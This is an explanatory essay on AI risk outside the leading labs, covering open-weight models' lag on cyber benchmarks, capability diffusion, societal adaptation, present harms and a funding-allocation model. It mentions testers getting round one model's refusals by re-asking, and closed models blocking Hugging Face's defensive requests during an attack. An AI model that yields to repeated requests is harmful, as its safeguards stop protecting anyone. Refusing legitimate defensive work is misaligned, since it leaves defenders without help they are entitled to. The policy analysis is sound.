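Even if OpenAI and Anthropic ran every test safely and refused every dangerous request, a criminal could still download another company's model. Some people would therefore rather focus on the wider field, from small developers to the hospitals and armies that use AI. They argue that safeguards at the leading companies achieve little once capabilities have spread. They also argue that harm depends on how people use AI, that society can prepare for capabilities it can't contain, and that worry about the frontier distracts from harm that ordinary systems already cause.

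### How far open-weight models trail

How soon the leaders' safeguards lose their effect depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

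Epoch AI's test for catching up was generous. An open-weight model counted as level if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the samples generated to allow for uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also warns that the leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

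The lag also changes with each release. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

A general average reveals little about any one dangerous skill, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model at hacking, and put its overall ability level with that of a December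 model.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

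Attackers may also care about price. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model. The DeepSeek model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

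### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why smaller developers keep catching up while the leaders stay ahead. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance and depends on how good the algorithms are. The model's performance is then

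*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. By the time a small company can train last year's best model, a large one can use the same progress to train something better, so the large company usually discovers new capabilities first.

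They cite figures showing that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a certain level of image recognition every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $28 million after one year and $2.2 million after three. Progress in language models may be faster or slower, so this is a rough guide.

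In practice the leaders also increase their spending and keep their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. But the lead shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling. Once a model can find every flaw in a program, for example, a better model can't find more, and followers catch up. Some dangerous capabilities might also first appear outside the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and specialised biological models of this kind could help someone design a weapon.

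Developers don't always have to pay for the training themselves, because they can download published weights, steal unpublished ones, or train a model on a leader's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, an American science adviser, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's models by training on their answers. If he is right, the leaders can lengthen the lag by watching more closely who uses their models and for what.

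Pilz and colleagues still think oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want the leaders to use the "critical period", between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people, to test their models and tell governments what is coming. But a leader's caution can't keep a capability scarce forever. If one company trained an uncontrollable model and kept it switched off, cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build another.

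### What a few months' lead buys

Anthropic tried to use the critical period in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release. AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce a jump of this size.

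An early check came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On UK AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

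However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying against a weakly defended network, the closed models had therefore lost much of their lead in a little over three months, though they still had a large lead in writing difficult exploits.

How much time a restricted release gives defenders also depends on other developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its API in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could still filter requests, but defenders' time runs out once a comparable model appears without good safeguards, whoever makes it.

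Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which suggests that defenders used their head start. Disclosing a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose a fix is ready two months into the head start and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. A quarter of the computers are still exposed if attackers catch up after four months, but only 3 percent if they catch up after seven. Now suppose the computers are hospital machines, and half of those remaining are updated each year rather than each month. Then 89 percent are still exposed after four months and 75 percent after seven. A longer head start does little for these hospitals unless someone also helps them update faster.

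A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Firefox's developers could reduce this danger without any action by OpenAI or Anthropic, either by shipping fixes sooner or by publishing them later.

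Z.ai created a short critical period of its own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable hacking models restricted. Even if every fix had been ready on the first day, only about 30 percent of the computers in the faster example would have installed it in those two weeks. Still, the delay is evidence that open-weight developers can be persuaded to hold back, at least briefly.

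Restrictions on access can also hurt defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on research by the analyst firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open-weight models instead. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

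The refusals are a good argument for verifying defenders in advance so that they can get help from a closed model in an emergency. They are a weaker argument for publishing the weights of every capable model, which would also help attackers. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risk apparently covered only closed models, although those are the models that developers can still withdraw.

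### Whether use matters more than the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the defences outside the AI companies even if capabilities didn't spread. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform society, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

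Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about misuse is that a model usually lacks the context to determine what its output is for. A marketer and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email to customers, so a model that refused every such request would annoy many honest people. The email provider can see that the same message went to a million addresses, the browser can detect a fake login page, and the bank can delay a suspicious payment, all using information that the model's developer doesn't have. They also oppose attempts to keep AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few points of failure.

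Accidents also depend on how a tool is used. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the tool through their medical records software. At Michigan's hospital, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. No frontier developer was involved, and a hospital could discover the problem only by checking the tool on its own patients.

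Businesses also use the wider field's models heavily. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. This figure overstates their share of the whole market, because businesses that use only OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly. But it shows that many businesses now depend on developers that the leaders' safeguards don't cover.

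Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander, working with the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, replied that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. The forecasters also expect AI to speed up AI research. A developer could do this on its own computers, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts wouldn't slow that research.

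The attack on Hugging Face is a better objection to the argument from use than any forecast, because no customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary precautions might have stopped it, but only OpenAI could have taken those precautions. The argument is convincing for fraud and bad automated decisions, but it doesn't apply to accidents inside a developer.

### Preparing for what cannot be contained

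Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) develop a broader version of this approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation intervenes later than the regulation of developers, which aims to influence which capabilities exist and who has them. People can adapt by *avoiding* the harmful use, *defending* against it while it is happening, or *remedying* the damage before it grows.

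In a ransomware attack on a hospital, criminals lock the hospital's files and demand payment. Police can make the crime less attractive by tracing and seizing ransom payments. The hospital can defend itself by installing updates and separating its scanners from its email. If the criminals get in anyway, offline backups and a practised routine for working on paper help keep patients safe. If these three kinds of measure each halved the expected harm, an eighth would remain. The backups would work whether the attackers used a stolen AI model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

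Because nobody can prepare for everything, Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response and puts it into practice. They define resilience as how well a society can keep this cycle going, and they apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Lennart Heim worked on both this paper and the one on compute efficiency. The two fit together because the critical period is when a society has to complete the cycle.

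Adaptation is weakest where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. In biology it may be better to control the materials, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. This is still a measure in the wider field, but it works by preventing the attack.

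Some defences are also intrusive. An AI system that protects a network may need permission to act on it without human approval, which creates a new risk. Detecting when AI is manipulating people could mean monitoring private messages. Companies may not build defensive tools that customers won't pay for, so governments might have to commission them.

The leading AI companies also affect how well adaptation works. A hospital or a software company can prepare much better if it knows what attackers will be able to do in six months, and the people testing the newest models are best placed to know. If the AI companies test badly or keep the results to themselves, the critical period passes before anyone else realises it has begun.

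### Present harms

Kroll and colleagues object to framing risk as coming "from AI", especially when this draws attention away from how harm arises in particular real systems. They list people who have lost jobs, opportunities, freedom or social services because of automated decisions. The systems behind these decisions are often far simpler than a frontier model.

One example is a program that American health providers used to choose which patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less treatment than white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in 2019 and calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 18 percent to 47 percent. The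 developers had worried about bias but had not seen that it could enter through the cost data. A test of whether an AI system helps people make bioweapons would not have found this fault, and a spending threshold of $1 billion would probably not have covered the company.

Military use falls largely outside the rules for frontier developers too. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American state laws on frontier developers apply only to companies. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the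 danger came mostly from how the army used the system, and better safety culture at OpenAI would have made no difference.

These harms are a strong reason to govern ordinary AI systems, but concern about frontier AI may not make people neglect these harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

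The experiments measured what the public worries about, not how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money. A parliamentary committee that spends a year on frontier AI may well have no time left for welfare algorithms. But much of the other effort can't be moved from one problem to the other. A lawyer who knows how benefits offices work can do far more about unfair refusals than about a model that escapes its test environment. Some measures, such as a duty to report incidents or protection for employees who speak up, help with both problems.

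### Weighing the two cases

A formula generalises the earlier comparison between spending a budget at the leaders and spending it in the wider field. Let *s* be the share of expected harm that the leaders' own conduct decides. Everything else, 1 − *s*, depends on the wider field. Let *r*ₗ be the fraction of the leaders' share that one more unit of effort would remove, and *r*_f the same fraction for the field. The next unit should go to the leaders if

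*s* × *r*ₗ > (1 − *s*) × *r*_f.

This is the same as asking whether *s* is larger than *r*_f ÷ (*r*ₗ + *r*_f). The leaders have to account for more than half of the harm if effort is equally effective in both places, but only more than a quarter if it is three times as effective at the leaders.

The spread of capabilities lowers *s* by limiting how much misuse the leaders' safeguards can prevent. Suppose a new capability is dangerous for five years, until defences catch up, and criminals can get it from an open-weight model after four months. If they would misuse it at a steady rate, the leaders' safeguards can block at most four months of misuse out of sixty, or 7 percent. An accident inside a leading company, however, counts towards *s* in full. Someone who mainly fears accidents and loss of control will therefore choose a high *s*, while someone who mainly fears fraud, terrorism or unfair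 decisions will choose a low one.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let one unit of effort be $10 million.

- **Mostly accidents.** The leaders decide 70 percent of the harm. A unit removes 2 percent of their share or 0.5 percent of the field's. Spent at the leaders, it reduces total harm by 1.4 percentage points (0.7 × 2). Spent in the field, it reduces the total by 0.15 points.
- **Mostly misuse and bad decisions.** The leaders decide 30 percent of the harm. A unit removes 1 percent of their share or 0.8 percent of the field's. It reduces the total by 0.30 points at the leaders and 0.56 points in the field.

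These results apply only to the first unit. The first evaluators at a developer might discover that nobody is monitoring the hacking tests, while the thirtieth would probably find something smaller. The same happens in the field, where the first grants can go to the hospitals with the worst security. Suppose that each unit spent in one place removes half as much harm as the previous unit spent there:

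| Unit spent in that place | Mostly accidents: leaders | Mostly accidents: field | Mostly misuse: leaders | Mostly misuse: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2nd | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3rd | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 4th | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5th | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A funder with five units, or $50 million, should spend each unit where it removes the most additional harm. In the accident case, four units go to the leaders and the fifth to the field, where it removes 0.15 points of harm rather than 0.09. This split gains only about 2 percent over spending everything at the leaders, so a funder who is confident of those numbers loses little by doing that instead. In the misuse case, three units go to the field and two to the leaders. This split removes 1.43 points of harm, almost a third more than the 1.09 points from spending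 everything in the field.

Returns don't always diminish, however. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, a terrorist can go to the tenth, so getting the last supplier to screen may reduce the risk more than getting the first nine to do so. An evaluator may likewise learn little until the company grants full access, including permission to read internal messages and talk freely to staff. When a measure works only if it is nearly complete, it is better to finish it than to start several others.

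The two rates also affect each other. If evaluators persuade a leader to warn software companies about new hacking abilities, their work at the leader makes every later unit spent in the field more effective. In the misuse case, raising the field's rate from 0.8 to 1 percent would add 0.14 points to the first unit spent there. A funder who credited the evaluators only with safer conduct inside the company would undervalue them.

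Nobody has measured *s* or either rate. Estimates of *s* differ mainly because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much it should count compared with harm that is already happening. The rates are easier to learn about, because a funder can record how many unmonitored tests an evaluator found for a given sum, or how much faster hospitals installed updates after receiving a grant, and use the results to decide where the next unit should go.
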